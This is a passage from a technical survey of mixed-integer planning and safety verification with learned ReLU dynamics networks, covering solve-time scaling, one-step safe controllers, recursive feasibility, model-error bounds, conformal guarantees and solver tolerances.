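A known starting state narrows the pre-activation bounds, mostly in the first steps. Take the dynamics from the two-step example, x⁺ = ReLU(x + u + 0.5) − 0.5, with a measured state of 0.2 and actions between −0.3 and 0.3. Interval arithmetic gives these ranges:

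| Step | State | ReLU input | Needs a binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | [0.4, 1.0] | no |
| 1 | [−0.1, 0.5] | [0.1, 1.3] | no |
| 2 | [−0.4, 0.8] | [−0.2, 1.6] | yes |

If the starting state could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the ReLU's input at step 0 would range from −0.8 to 1.8, and the ReLU would need a binary variable at that step. When the starting state is known, only the action can vary this input. By step 2, the state depends on two earlier actions, so its range is wider, and it keeps widening with every step.

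Free actions therefore offset part of the gain. In the pendulum check, the solver chose only two numbers, the starting angle and angular velocity, because the controller determined every torque. A planner with two actions per step and a horizon of ten must choose twenty. Free actions can also push trajectories apart, whereas a stabilising controller pulls them together, so a planner's bounds in late steps may be looser than a verifier's.

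The planner's main advantage is that it can stop early, because every feasible solution is a complete plan. If a plan has an objective value of 100 and the optimality gap is 20%, the minimum on the learned model is at least 80. Later solves can still improve every action after the first.

### HD-MILP-Plan against two alternatives

Wu and colleagues tested their planner, HD-MILP-Plan, on reservoir, heating and navigation problems. They trained each dynamics network on 100,000 simulated transitions and chose the depth that gave the best predictions on held-out data.

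| Task | Hidden layers | Smaller problems | Large problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoirs | 1 | 3 or 4 reservoirs, 10 or 20 steps | 10 reservoirs, 10 or 20 steps |
| Heating | 1 | 3 or 6 rooms, 10 or 20 steps | 60 rooms, 2 steps |
| Navigation | 2 | 8-by-8 or 10-by-10 area, 8 or 10 steps | moves half as long, 20 steps |

Wu and colleagues ran the CPLEX solver on a laptop with a total limit of one hour per problem. They executed the actions in a simulator that used the true equations, so the scores include the effect of model error.

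One baseline was a hand-written policy for each task. The reservoir policy releases water above a preset middle level, the heating policy heats any room below the middle of its comfortable range, and the navigation policy heads straight for the goal. The other baseline, TF-Plan, chains copies of the same dynamics network, keeps their weights fixed and adjusts the actions by gradient descent to improve the total reward. Since gradient descent can get stuck at a poor plan, TF-Plan starts from many random action sequences in parallel and keeps the best result. It clips the actions to their limits after every update, but it can't enforce general constraints on the states or bound how much better another plan could be.

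Both planners scored significantly better than the hand-written policies on 10 of the 12 smaller problems. On the reservoirs, HD-MILP-Plan's total reward was 15% higher on average. With three rooms to heat, its results were almost identical to the policy's. With six rooms, the planners did better because the policy ignores the heat that passes between rooms. In navigation, the policy went into the slippery centre and ran out of steps, while both planners went around it.

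TF-Plan, which uses gradient descent, generally scored worse than HD-MILP-Plan solved to optimality but better than HD-MILP-Plan stopped at a 20% optimality gap. With four reservoirs, TF-Plan also beat the plans that were optimal under the learned model, which relied on that model's errors.

TF-Plan was much faster in navigation, slightly slower on the reservoirs and about as fast in heating. It ran on a graphics processor, so these times reflect the hardware as well as the algorithms.

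On the large problems, HD-MILP-Plan scored best in the ten-reservoir and 60-room cases. In the large navigation problem, the solver sometimes found no plan within the hour that was feasible under the learned model, not even one that was not proved optimal. HD-MILP-Plan then took no action, which scored poorly. Wu and colleagues attribute these failures to the deeper network and the longer horizon.

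### Did solve time really grow linearly?

Wu and colleagues plotted run time against the number of variables for all their problems and found roughly linear growth. In the pendulum check with NSVerify, an eightfold increase in program size multiplied the run time by more than a thousand. The known starting state, the shallow networks, the time limit and the mix of problems could each help explain the difference.

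Experiments on one-step problems let us examine the first two. In *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wei and Liu (2021) trained ReLU networks on the motion of a simple vehicle whose state is its position in the plane, speed and heading, and whose actions are an acceleration and a turning rate. Their method, MIND, starts from a known state and finds the action that brings the predicted next state closest to a reference. The table shows the average time in seconds, with a cut-off at two seconds and a dash for sizes they did not test.

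| ReLUs per layer | 1 hidden layer | 2 hidden layers | 3 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.033 | 0.340 | 0.884 |
| 100 | 0.098 | 1.654 | over 2 |
| 200 | 0.294 | over 2 | over 2 |
| 300 | 0.696 | – | – |
| 500 | over 2 | – | – |

Even with a known initial state, solve time grew faster than linearly with the number of ReLUs. With one hidden layer, six times as many ReLUs took 21 times as long. Hu, Lan and Liu (2024), in *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation*, ran the same method without the two-second cut-off and found that going from two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs to three multiplied the time by 170 to 670, depending on the task and objective.

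Depth affects solve time more than the number of ReLUs does. In Wei and Liu's test, 200 ReLUs took 0.294 seconds in one layer and 1.654 seconds in two. The reservoir and heating networks have only one hidden layer, which probably kept their solve times down. Wu and colleagues also found that depth affected their basic encoding more than problem size did. But twenty copies of a one-layer network form a chain of twenty ReLU layers, so shallow networks alone do not explain why a longer horizon adds so little solve time.

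Heating may also be an unusually easy problem. A linear model predicted the three-room system with a mean squared error of 710, compared with 520 for the network with one hidden layer. The ReLUs therefore add only a small correction to a nearly linear system, and relaxing them may change the objective very little.

The time limit flattens the trend at the upper end, because even a problem that needs ten hours cannot appear in the plot with a time much above one hour.

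The mix of problems may matter most. The plot combines all three tasks, and the number of variables depends on the horizon and on the network's width and depth. The 60-room problem has a wide network, with 256 ReLUs, but a horizon of only two steps, so it adds many variables without a long chain of dependent layers. The pendulum check changed only the horizon.

The plot therefore does not show that planning time grows linearly with the horizon. Wu and colleagues warn that the number of variables is a poor predictor of solve time. A direct test would use one network and one task and vary only T, with a time limit high enough for every run to finish.

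Long horizons were enough of a problem that part of the same group tried to strengthen the program. Say, Sanner and Thiébaux (2019), in *Reward Potentials for Planning with Learned Neural Network Transition Models*, blame its weak linear relaxation on the large number of big-M constraints. They give each ReLU i two numbers, one for its active state and one for its inactive state, and add the constraint

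reward at step t ≤ Σ (v_i^on·δ_i + v_i^off·(1 − δ_i)).

The numbers in the inequality are chosen so that it holds for every allowed state and action. Solving a small optimization problem gives candidate values, and a mixed-integer program with one copy of the network finds the state and action that violate the inequality most. That case is added to the small problem as a constraint, and the two are solved in turn until no violation remains. The same inequality is valid at every step of the horizon, so the numbers need to be computed only once.

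The toy function from the background section shows the effect. Let the reward be max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1), whose true maximum is 1 and whose root bound was 1.5. It is zero or less when the first ReLU is inactive and never exceeds 1, so one valid choice of numbers gives

reward ≤ δ₁.

Since δ₁ is at most 1 even in the relaxation, the root bound falls to 1 and the solver does not need to branch. For learned dynamics, Say and colleagues report that finding the numbers is worth the time over long horizons.

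### Safe control one step ahead

MIND tracked its references almost perfectly at a horizon of one step. Wei and Liu generated 500 reference waypoints for each network by feeding random actions through that network, so an exact match was always possible. For the network with two hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, MIND took 0.36 seconds per step and had an average error below 10⁻⁸. Trying 100,000 random actions and keeping the best took 2.1 seconds and left an error of 0.012. Ipopt, a general nonlinear solver, took 0.03 seconds but often stopped at a poor local optimum, and its average error was 1.87.

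A good next state can still lead to a dead end. Suppose a vehicle with position p and speed v moves by

p⁺ = p + v,  v⁺ = v + u,

where u is at least −1, and it must never pass p = 4. At p = 0 and v = 3, the next position is 3, which is safe. But the speed cannot fall below 2, so the position after that is at least 5. A one-step controller finds a safe action the first time and has none the second time.

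Wei and Liu therefore replace the plain safety condition with a stricter one that also takes speed into account. For an obstacle at distance d, they require φ ≤ 0, where

φ = d_min^α₁ − d^α₁ − α₂·ḋ + β,

d_min is the smallest permitted distance, and ḋ is the rate at which the distance grows. When the vehicle approaches the obstacle, ḋ is negative, φ rises, and the controller has to brake earlier. If φ is already positive, the controller must reduce it at every step. To keep the program linear, Wei and Liu replace φ at the next state by its first-order approximation around the current one.

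The three parameters must be strict enough to prevent dead ends. Wei and Liu sample 40,000 states, count those with no action that satisfies the condition, and use an evolutionary search to reduce this count. MIND with this search is called MIND-SIS. The table compares the learned condition with the plain one and with parameters chosen by hand, on 100 random tasks of each kind. A task counts as a success if the vehicle never violates the original safety limit and never runs out of allowed actions.

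| Condition | Avoiding an obstacle | Following at a safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance limit | 0% | 43% |
| Parameters chosen by hand | 89% | 82% |
| Learned parameters | 100% | 100% |

The 0% partly reflects the starting states Wei and Liu chose. The vehicle in these tests also moved exactly as the network predicted, so the results measure how well the controller handles the learned model, without any model error.

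There may be dead ends between the samples even if none of the samples is one. Wei and Liu prove that there are none if the samples are dense enough and every sampled state has an action that meets the condition with a certain margin. The required margin grows with the spacing of the samples and with how steeply φ and the dynamics can change. In four dimensions, 40,000 samples are equivalent to a grid with only about 14 values per state variable, and the number of samples needed for a fixed spacing grows exponentially with the number of variables.

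### Replacing the binaries with a relaxation

Hu and colleagues wanted the same kind of controller to run in real time. Their method, BOND, also looks one step ahead, but it drops the binary variables. Each ReLU output must still be at least zero and at least the input a, and a polynomial limits it from above. With degree 1, the polynomial is the top side of the triangle relaxation. With degree 2 and inputs between −1 and 1, the limit is

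y ≤ (a + 1)²/4,

which allows 0.25 at a = 0, where the triangle allows 0.5. The tighter limit has a drawback. The points below a curve that bends upwards do not form a convex set, so the program is no longer a linear or convex one, and CPLEX could not solve it. Hu and colleagues used Ipopt for this version.

In both versions, the solver can choose a next state that the network would not predict. BOND therefore requires every next state within the relaxed range to be safe, which calls for a stricter safety condition. Computing this condition in advance took 19.4 hours, compared with 4.6 hours for the original.

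Hu and colleagues describe BOND as 10 to 100 times faster than MIND-SIS. The table gives the average time per step on an obstacle-avoidance task with a linear objective and layers of 100 ReLUs. The error, in brackets, is the distance between the next state the solver chose and the one the network produced.

| Hidden layers | MIND-SIS | BOND, degree 1 | BOND, degree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 s (10⁻⁹) | 0.003 s (0.11) | 0.030 s (0.07) |
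| 2 | 0.255 s (10⁻⁹) | 0.008 s (0.09) | 0.716 s (0.03) |
| 3 | 151 s (10⁻⁹) | 0.028 s (0.09) | 2.76 s (0.08) |

Across both tasks and both kinds of objective, degree 1 gave speed-ups by factors of 7 to more than 5,000. Degree 2 was 1.7 to 2.8 times slower than MIND-SIS in all four tests with two hidden layers. The claimed range therefore covers only roughly the middle of the results, which vary widely.

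The degree-1 version in effect stops at the root relaxation, so the comparison measures how much time branching adds and how much error it removes. With one hidden layer, branching removes the error and takes 0.06 seconds per step, but with three it takes minutes, which is too slow for a moving vehicle. An error of 0.1 matters when the vehicle has to stay 0.5 away from an obstacle. In one run, the relaxed controller caused a collision with the original safety condition but avoided the obstacle with the stricter one.

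Tighter bounds L and U also sped up the exact method. When Hu and colleagues replaced interval bounds with bounds from a dual relaxation, MIND-SIS's time on the network with two hidden layers fell from 0.51 to 0.34 seconds in obstacle avoidance and from 0.37 to 0.27 seconds in following.

### Tracking with uncertain predictions

Neither method accounts for errors in the network's predictions, the sensor's state measurements or the motor's actions. *System-level Safety Guard* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes a known limit on each of these errors and looks for an action that is safe for every combination of errors within the limits.

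The running example shows how this changes the choice of action. Suppose the measured state is 0.2, the next state must not exceed 0.3, and the ReLU is active, so the network predicts x + u. If the measurement and prediction are exact, any action up to 0.1 is allowed. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.1 and the prediction by 0.05, the next state could be as high as 0.35 + u, so the action must be −0.05 or less.

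In a larger network, the program has to propagate an interval through every layer. The interval's endpoints depend on the action the solver chooses and can't be computed beforehand, so Li and colleagues make them variables of the program. For each ReLU, three binary variables, exactly one of which equals 1, record whether the input interval lies below zero, lies above zero or contains zero. Other binary variables ensure that the whole box of possible next states misses each obstacle. The objective is to minimize the distance from the reference to the farthest corner of this box.

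Li and colleagues prove that if the program has a solution and all the errors stay within their limits, the next state of the real system is safe. However, the program may have no solution even when a safe action exists, because interval propagation usually makes the box too large.

They tested the method on two simulated systems, again with a horizon of one step. The first was a robot that can move in any direction, with a hand-built network of four ReLUs. The second was a car in a maze, with a trained network that had hidden layers of eight and four ReLUs. Solving took about 0.16 seconds per step for the robot and 0.14 for the car, and neither hit an obstacle. The car's 12 ReLUs alone require 36 binary variables. A network the size of Wei and Liu's smallest would require 150, and the published times do not show how well the method would work at that size.

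The authors describe how to extend the program to several steps by using each box of predicted states as the input to the next step. The box would then grow at every step because of both the errors and wrapping.

### Removing ReLUs during training

Another way to speed up planning is to train a dynamics network with few ReLUs. *Model-Based Control with Sparse Neural Dynamics* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) starts with an ordinary network and replaces most of its ReLUs with either the identity function or zero. Only the remaining ReLUs need binary variables. Unlike ordinary pruning, replacing a ReLU with the identity function keeps the unit but makes it linear.

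Choosing among three options for every unit is itself a hard discrete problem. Liu and colleagues give each unit a probability for each option and use a smooth approximation to random choice, so that gradient descent can adjust the probabilities together with the weights. A penalty discourages keeping ReLUs. Training then proceeds in stages:

1. Rank the units by how strongly their probabilities favour one of the two linear options.
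2. Fix the highest-ranked units to their preferred option, leaving a set number of ReLUs.
3. Continue training the weights and the remaining probabilities.
4. Lower the permitted number of ReLUs and repeat.

The result is a series of models with fewer and fewer ReLUs, from which an engineer can choose the simplest one that controls the system well enough.

Liu and colleagues first tested their method on two functions, each made of four linear pieces. The method recovered the pieces and reduced each network to two ReLUs, which is the minimum because a single ReLU can produce only two pieces.

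The main experiments include pushing and sorting objects and handling a rope. The long-term prediction errors of models with different numbers of ReLUs largely overlapped, so removing ReLUs reduced accuracy only a little. Each ReLU adds one binary variable per time step to the planning program, so shrinking a network from 200 ReLUs to 20 reduces a ten-step program from 2,000 binaries to 200. Liu and colleagues found that mixed-integer planning consistently gave better open-loop plans than MPPI, a widely used sampling method, at the levels of sparsity they compared. They also report better closed-loop control than existing methods, in simulation and on real hardware.

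A slightly less accurate model can be the better choice if it helps the solver find a good plan. The controller measures the state again after each action, so it can correct small prediction errors, but it can't correct in the same way when the solver returns a poor plan or none.

The method takes the bounds L and U from the values that occur when recorded data passes through the network. These bounds are unproved, so the solver may miss a good plan, but any plan it returns still follows the network exactly.

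### Branching on actions

Sparse training reduces the number of binary variables, but the search still branches on ReLUs. BaB-ND, a planner that Shen, Yu and colleagues presented in 2024, branches on the actions instead. It splits the range of an action in two, bounds the best possible objective in each half and discards any half whose bound is no better than the objective of the best plan found so far. It computes these bounds on a graphics processor, using linear bound propagation adapted from the verifier α,β-CROWN. A separate search finds the plans used in the comparison.

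The toy function again makes the difference clear. Let the solver choose one action u between −2 and 2 to maximise

max(0, u) − 2·max(0, u − 1).

Splitting the range at zero leaves two halves. In the lower half, both ReLUs are inactive and the value is 0. In the upper half, the first ReLU returns u. The second is still unstable, but its output is at least 0.5(u − 1), so the value is at most

u − 2·0.5(u − 1) = 1.

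Setting u = 1 gives exactly 1, so this is the optimum. The search needed only one split and finished without branching on whether the second ReLU was active.

Each additional ReLU can add a binary variable at every time step of a mixed-integer program. In BaB-ND, it adds no variable to branch on, though each bound takes more computation and may be looser. BaB-ND should therefore have its greatest advantage when the network is large and there are few actions.

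A longer horizon makes planning harder for both mixed-integer programming and BaB-ND. Each step adds another copy of the network to the mixed-integer program. In BaB-ND, each step adds new action ranges to divide and another copy of the network through which the bounds can loosen. Twenty steps with two actions each give 40 ranges, and halving each range once produces 2⁴⁰ pieces. BaB-ND is practical only if it can discard most pieces early, or if the operator accepts a good plan without a proof that it is optimal. Shen and colleagues designed it for the second case, in tasks such as pushing objects around obstacles, sorting objects and routing a rope.

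### Keeping the next problem feasible

A controller is recursively feasible if having a solution at one step guarantees that one will exist at the next, after the new measurement. The controller in the braking example lacks this property, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their one-step method does not guarantee it either.

With a longer horizon, the controller detects some dead ends earlier. With two steps, the program for p = 0 and v = 3 has no solution, because the second position is at least 5. The controller would have avoided this state if its horizon had covered the whole braking distance. But with any fixed horizon, the last predicted state can itself be a dead end.

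The usual remedy is to require the last state to lie in a control invariant set. This is a set of safe states from which some allowed action always leads back into the set. It differs from the invariant sets in the previous section, where a fixed controller determined the action. For whole-number speeds of zero or more in the braking example, one such set is

p + v(v + 1)/2 ≤ 4.

The fraction is the distance the vehicle travels if it brakes as hard as possible. When the vehicle brakes by 1, it moves forward by v and its remaining braking distance shrinks by v, so the total does not change. Once stopped, it can stay where it is. The state p = 0, v = 3 has a total of 6, so it lies outside.

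This requirement makes recursive feasibility easy to prove. Suppose the solver has found safe actions u₀, …, u_{T−1} that end in the set, and the operator applies u₀, moving the system to the predicted state x₁. The remaining actions u₁, …, u_{T−1} are still safe and still end in the set, and one more allowed action keeps the system there. Together, these actions form a feasible plan for the next problem. This plan is available before the new search begins, so the planner can use it if time runs out.

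There is no simple formula for the control invariant set of a learned network, so *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) computes it iteratively. The basic idea is to start from the safe states and repeatedly remove those from which no action leads back into the remaining set. The paper's algorithms stop after finitely many rounds. The predictive controller then includes the resulting set as a constraint in its mixed-integer program. The paper demonstrates this approach in a simulated driving task.

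Most of the computation happens before the system runs, as with Wei and Liu's safety condition. The set can be smaller than the largest possible one, and the controller then rejects some states from which it could have continued safely. The argument above also holds only if the system moves to x₁. If the network predicts a slightly different state, the remaining plan may no longer be feasible, so the set and the constraints need a margin for the prediction error.

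## What a result on the learned model says about the plant

When a solver proves a full-horizon program infeasible, no trajectory of the two networks violates the property from any starting state in the set, at any step in the query. This result is about the dynamics network f and may not hold for the plant. For example, if f predicts that a vehicle stops at 3.9 metres but the real vehicle stops at 4.1, a proof that the predicted position never passes 4 metres is correct even though the real vehicle passes that point. Conversely, a violation found on the learned model may not occur in the plant.

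### Adding the error to the program

To extend a proof to the plant, an analyst needs a number ε such that the prediction of f differs from the plant's next state by at most ε, at every state and action that the real loop can visit. The program then gets a free error term at each step:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) + w_t,  −ε ≤ w_t ≤ ε.

The disturbance adds one continuous variable per state variable and time step, and no binaries. The method works because every trajectory of the plant is also a trajectory of the network with a suitable disturbance, as *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) explains. So if the program with these added variables has no solution, the plant has no violation either.

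In the two-step example, the loop halves every positive state, and x₁ is at most 0.5. With the error term, x₁ can reach 0.5 + ε. The controller measures this larger state and halves it, and the second step adds another ε, so the largest x₂ is

0.5(0.5 + ε) + ε = 0.25 + 1.5ε.

The claim that x₂ stays below 0.3 holds only if ε is below 1/30, or about 0.033. At ε = 0.05 it fails, because a plant that starts at 1 could move to 0.55 instead of 0.5 and then to 0.325.

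The analyst also has to recompute the bounds L and U, because the old ones would exclude some of the trajectories that the error term adds. Without errors, the input to the second dynamics ReLU lies between 0 and 0.75, so the unit is stable. With ε = 0.05, the range is −0.05 to 0.775, and the unit needs a binary variable again.

The bound ε must hold at the states the plant visits, but those states depend on the errors themselves. Establishing ε over a fixed region that contains the starting set avoids this circularity. While the state is in this region, the error is at most ε, so the enlarged program allows the next state. If solving the program shows that all such states also lie in the region, the same argument applies at each step up to the horizon. In the example with ε = 0.05, x₁ lies between −0.55 and 0.55, so an error bound over the interval [−1, 1] is enough. For a controller, the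 bound has to hold only for the action it would choose in each state. A planner may choose any permitted action, so its bound has to hold for all of them.

A solution of the enlarged program does not prove that the plant violates the limit, because it may combine model errors that never occur in the plant. Some violations do carry over, however. If x₀ = 1, the model gives x₂ = 0.25, and the plant's x₂ is at least 0.25 − 1.5ε whatever the errors are. The plant therefore exceeds the limit of 0.2 if ε is below 1/30.

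The free error term suits verification, where the solver should search for the worst case. In a planning program, though, the solver would select whichever errors gave its plan the best objective value. A safe plan has to work for every error within the limits, so Li and colleagues propagated an interval of possible states in their tracking controller.

### How the error grows with the horizon

Let F(x) = f(x, π(x)) be one step of the learned loop, and let K be a Lipschitz constant of F, meaning that the next states of any two states are at most K times as far apart as the states themselves. Start the plant and the model in the same state and let e_t be the distance between them after t steps. The plant's next state is within ε of F applied to the plant's current state, and that prediction is within K·e_t of the model's own next state. So

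e_{t+1} ≤ ε + K·e_t,

and since e₀ = 0,

e_T ≤ ε(1 + K + K² + … + K^{T−1}).

For K = 1 the sum is T, and for K below 1 it never exceeds 1/(1 − K). The table shows the largest possible error as a multiple of ε.

| Steps T | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 1.2 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 | 3 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 8 | 16.5 | 255 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 20 | 187 | about 1 million |

The value of K depends on how the analyst measures distance. The rotating loop from the comparison of methods has K = 0.8 for ordinary straight-line distance, which keeps the error below 5ε at every step. For the largest coordinate difference, the same loop has K = 1.13, and the error bound grows without limit with the number of steps.

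This formula is usually more pessimistic than the program with w_t. In the two-step example, F has slope 1 between −0.5 and 0, so K = 1 and the formula gives 2ε instead of 1.5ε. An analyst who knows only separate constants for the two networks has to use the bound K ≤ K_x + K_u·K_π, where K_x and K_u limit how strongly f responds to the state and the action, and K_π limits how strongly the controller responds to the state. Here that bound is 1 + 1·0.5 = 1.5, which gives an error of 2.5ε, because it doesn't account for the controller's action opposing the state. The query then tolerates an ε of only 0.02.

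Akintunde and colleagues acknowledged that approximation error matters more over more steps and requires increasingly accurate models, but their program has no error term. Their published traces allow a rough estimate of that error. In three single steps, the learned pendulum's next velocities are −0.200, −0.075 and −0.176, while the equations of motion give −0.204, −0.079 and −0.181 for the same states and torques. Rounding in the printed figures explains at most 0.002 of each difference. The learned velocity is about 0.0045 too high each time, presumably because of the network that approximates the sine.

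The one-step violation, a velocity of −0.20 or below, remains after this correction because the true equations carry the pendulum slightly further left. The error is a greater concern for the eight-step proofs. If it were the same size at every step and the torques did not change, it would shift the angle by about 0.008 radians, more than the smallest threshold tested (π/500, or 0.006). In these traces, the shift makes the model lean further right than the plant, which makes the check stricter, but three steps are too few to show that this holds everywhere.

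### Average and largest test errors

The 2018 definition of a learned environment requires an error of at most ε under some error metric, and Akintunde and colleagues give the average difference on a representative sample as one possible metric. An average is reasonable for comparing networks, but it can't supply the limit on w_t. If the error is 0.001 at 999 test points and 1 at the remaining one, the average is about 0.002, yet a solver can still search near the point with the large error. They also cite the theorem that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, but this theorem doesn't bound the error of the trained network.

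Mathiesen and colleagues measured this gap on a network that predicts 50 future states of a simple nonlinear system. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, or a typical error of about 0.045, but their verifier found 29 counterexamples where the error exceeded 0.1. The verifier certified the 0.1 bound on 99.03% of the domain, so an analyst could still use the bound by proving that trajectories stay in the certified part.

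The largest error in a sample is a better candidate for the error limit than the average. For their car, Li and colleagues densely sampled the states and actions and took the largest error in each coordinate, which was 0.02 metres in position and 1.5 degrees in heading. The true maximum could be higher at points they did not sample. Their safety theorem assumes that the error never exceeds the limit, so the guarantee for the car depends on how well the sample covers the domain.

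A Lipschitz constant can fill the space between samples. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use

ε = L_e·b + e_max,

where e_max is the largest error at a training point, b is the greatest distance from any point in the domain to its nearest training point, and L_e is a Lipschitz constant of the error itself. In their one-dimensional illustration, L_e = 0.192, b = 0.363 and e_max = 0.116, which gives ε = 0.186. A network that follows the plant's slopes closely has a small L_e even if the plant itself changes steeply.

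L_e is unknown when the plant is unknown, so Knuth and colleagues estimate it from the steepest slopes between pairs of samples. They fit an extreme-value distribution to these slopes, which gives an upper estimate with a chosen probability. That probability is valid only in the limit of infinitely many samples. The method also needs a deterministic plant, because two different outcomes from the same state and action would imply an infinite slope. As with the sampled safety condition of MIND, b shrinks slowly when there are many state variables.

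### Proved bounds from known equations

If the plant's equations are known, a verifier can prove that the error bound ε holds over the whole domain. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) does this by alternating between training and checking, using counterexamples to the error bound to guide the next round of training. The check is slow because the solver has to handle nonlinear equations and a network together.

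Mathiesen and colleagues avoid this by dividing the domain into boxes. Within each box, they replace the equations with a linear approximation plus a proved interval for the remainder, then check whether a ReLU network stays close to a linear function. If a counterexample is an artefact of the approximation, they split the box and try again. For networks with three layers of 64 units, the check took 0.56 seconds on a water tank, compared with 459 seconds for dReal, the solver that Abate and colleagues used. A spacecraft model with seven state variables took 95 seconds, and dReal did not finish within an hour. Many of these systems run in continuous time, where ε bounds the error in the rate of change, so an analyst would have to convert it into a bound on the error per time step before using it in the full-horizon program.

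The computation required rises quickly for larger networks. The same paper compresses a learned model of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system with three state variables, from five layers of 1,024 ReLUs to five layers of 128. Proving that the two networks differ by at most 0.6 took 89 hours and about 3.5 million boxes. The smaller network needs fewer binary variables, but its error against the plant could be as large as 0.6 plus the larger network's own error.

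A learned model is also least necessary when the equations are known. For the pendulum, a bound on the sine network's error would be easy to prove and would extend the eight-step results to the equations of motion, though it would not cover friction and wear in a physical pendulum. No such proof is available for the reservoirs and heating systems, whose equations are unknown.

### Statistical bounds

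Conformal prediction needs no equations for the plant and works with any trained model. The analyst sets aside transitions not used in training, say 999 of them, sorts their prediction errors and takes the 990th smallest as a limit q. If the next transition is exchangeable with these, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it is at most q with probability at least 99%.

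A trajectory has T errors, and all must stay within their limits. One option is to divide the failure probability among the steps. For a total of 1% over 20 steps, each step may fail with probability 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 held-out transitions per step. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, point out that such bounds can be overly conservative. They instead use an existing method that calibrates a single score for each held-out trajectory, the largest of its weighted errors. If the program with the resulting limits on w_t is infeasible, every trajectory whose errors stay within those limits is safe, so a random trajectory is safe with probability at least 99%.

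Ma and colleagues combine conformal bounds with reachability analysis of a learned dynamics network, and train controllers to be verified over long horizons. In seven experiments covering cart-pole, lane following, drones and navigation, they report stronger guarantees than the baselines. Their method also allows random dynamics, which rule out a Lipschitz bound of the kind Knuth and colleagues use.

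Unlike the solver's proof, which covers every starting state, a conformal guarantee covers random draws and allows errors of any size in the remaining 1%. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that a conformal set need not be close to the full set of reachable states. The basic guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration samples, so an unlucky sample can give an error limit that is too small. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses a stricter version that holds, with a stated confidence, for the set actually computed.

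Exchangeability fails when the data come from one controller and the plant runs under another, because the new controller takes the plant to different states. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) addresses this by dividing the states into regions and enlarging the limit in each. It assumes that the distribution of errors changes only gradually from state to state, so this method also depends on a Lipschitz constant. The simplest precaution for a fixed controller is to calibrate on trajectories from that controller and to recalibrate after any retraining.

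### When the search favours the model's mistakes

An optimiser chooses its states and actions, so they are not random draws. If a thousand plans are equally good on the plant and the model's error is different for each, the plan with the highest predicted score is the one with the largest overestimate. Constraints make this worse because the best plan often lies exactly at a limit, where any error in the wrong direction means the plan violates that limit. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues, 2025) describes this as systematic exploitation of small errors in learned constraints, and says that the resulting solutions frequently violate the true constraints.

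In the four-reservoir task, which used learned dynamics, HD-MILP-Plan chose actions meant to distribute water among several reservoirs for a higher reward. Wu and colleagues found that these actions broke the safety threshold in the simulator because of errors in the network. The penalty for one unit of water below the safe range is as large as the penalty for 1,000 units of deviation from the middle level, so TF-Plan, the gradient-descent planner, scored better on this task. The violation occurred even though the network's mean squared test error was about 136 times smaller than that of a linear model.

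This result comes from one task, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether a more thorough search finds more harmful errors in general. But it shows that proven optimality on f does not rule out a violation on the plant.

Liu and colleagues remark that global optimisation needs a model that is reasonably accurate everywhere, because the solver may go far from the training data. They expect their sparse networks to help, since a simpler model usually has smaller errors away from those data than a very complicated one. They also suggest trust-region constraints to keep the plan in regions that the data cover. A box around the recorded states and actions needs only linear constraints, but it may exclude the best plan, and the model can still be wrong inside it.

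Ovalle and colleagues instead build a conformal margin into the mixed-integer program. A second model predicts the size of the error at each point, and calibration scales that prediction, so the margin is wide where the model is unreliable. The whole resulting interval must satisfy the constraint. Solutions are truly feasible with probability at least 1 − α if, among truly feasible points, whether the interval contains the true value is independent of whether the point satisfies the program's constraints. Their experiments reached the intended rates, but this assumption is hard to check and would fail if the optimization favored points where the error is underestimated.

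Verification can miss a real violation when the learned model predicts a safe state but the plant would reach a dangerous one. The solver then reports no violation, and only a valid ε or further tests on the plant can reveal the problem. The opposite error leads the solver to report a violation that a simulation can refute.

### Solver tolerances

Besides rounding numbers, commercial solvers accept small constraint violations. Suppose a solver treats any δ within 10⁻⁵ of 0 or 1 as an integer, and every big-M constant, including U, is 100,000. When δ = 10⁻⁵, the solver treats the ReLU as inactive, but the constraint y ≤ Uδ allows an output of 1 instead of 0.

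This is enough to produce a false violation in the two-step example. From x₀ = 0, the networks stay at 0, and the second dynamics ReLU has an input and output of 0.5. With γ₁ = 10⁻⁵, the constraints allow any output from 0.5 to 1, so the solver may return 0.8 and report that x₂ reaches 0.3. With the interval bound U = 1.5, an inactive unit's output could be at most 0.000015. A loose constant therefore magnifies the tolerance as well as slowing the search.

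Replaying the reported trajectory through the two networks reveals a false violation like this one. If the replayed states match the reported ones, the next test is to run the true equations, a better simulator or the plant itself from the same initial state.

When the solver reports infeasibility, there is no trajectory to replay. Tolerances by themselves only add solutions, so they cannot cause the solver to miss a violation. Rounding can, because it can make the solver compute a wrong bound and discard a branch that contains a violation. Rounding during bound tightening can also leave L or U slightly too narrow. One precaution is to widen the computed bounds a little, keeping them far below 100,000, and solve again with a stricter query, such as x₂ ≥ 0.299 instead of 0.3. If the program is still infeasible, a numerical error smaller than 0.001 in the bound on x₂ cannot have caused the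 original result.

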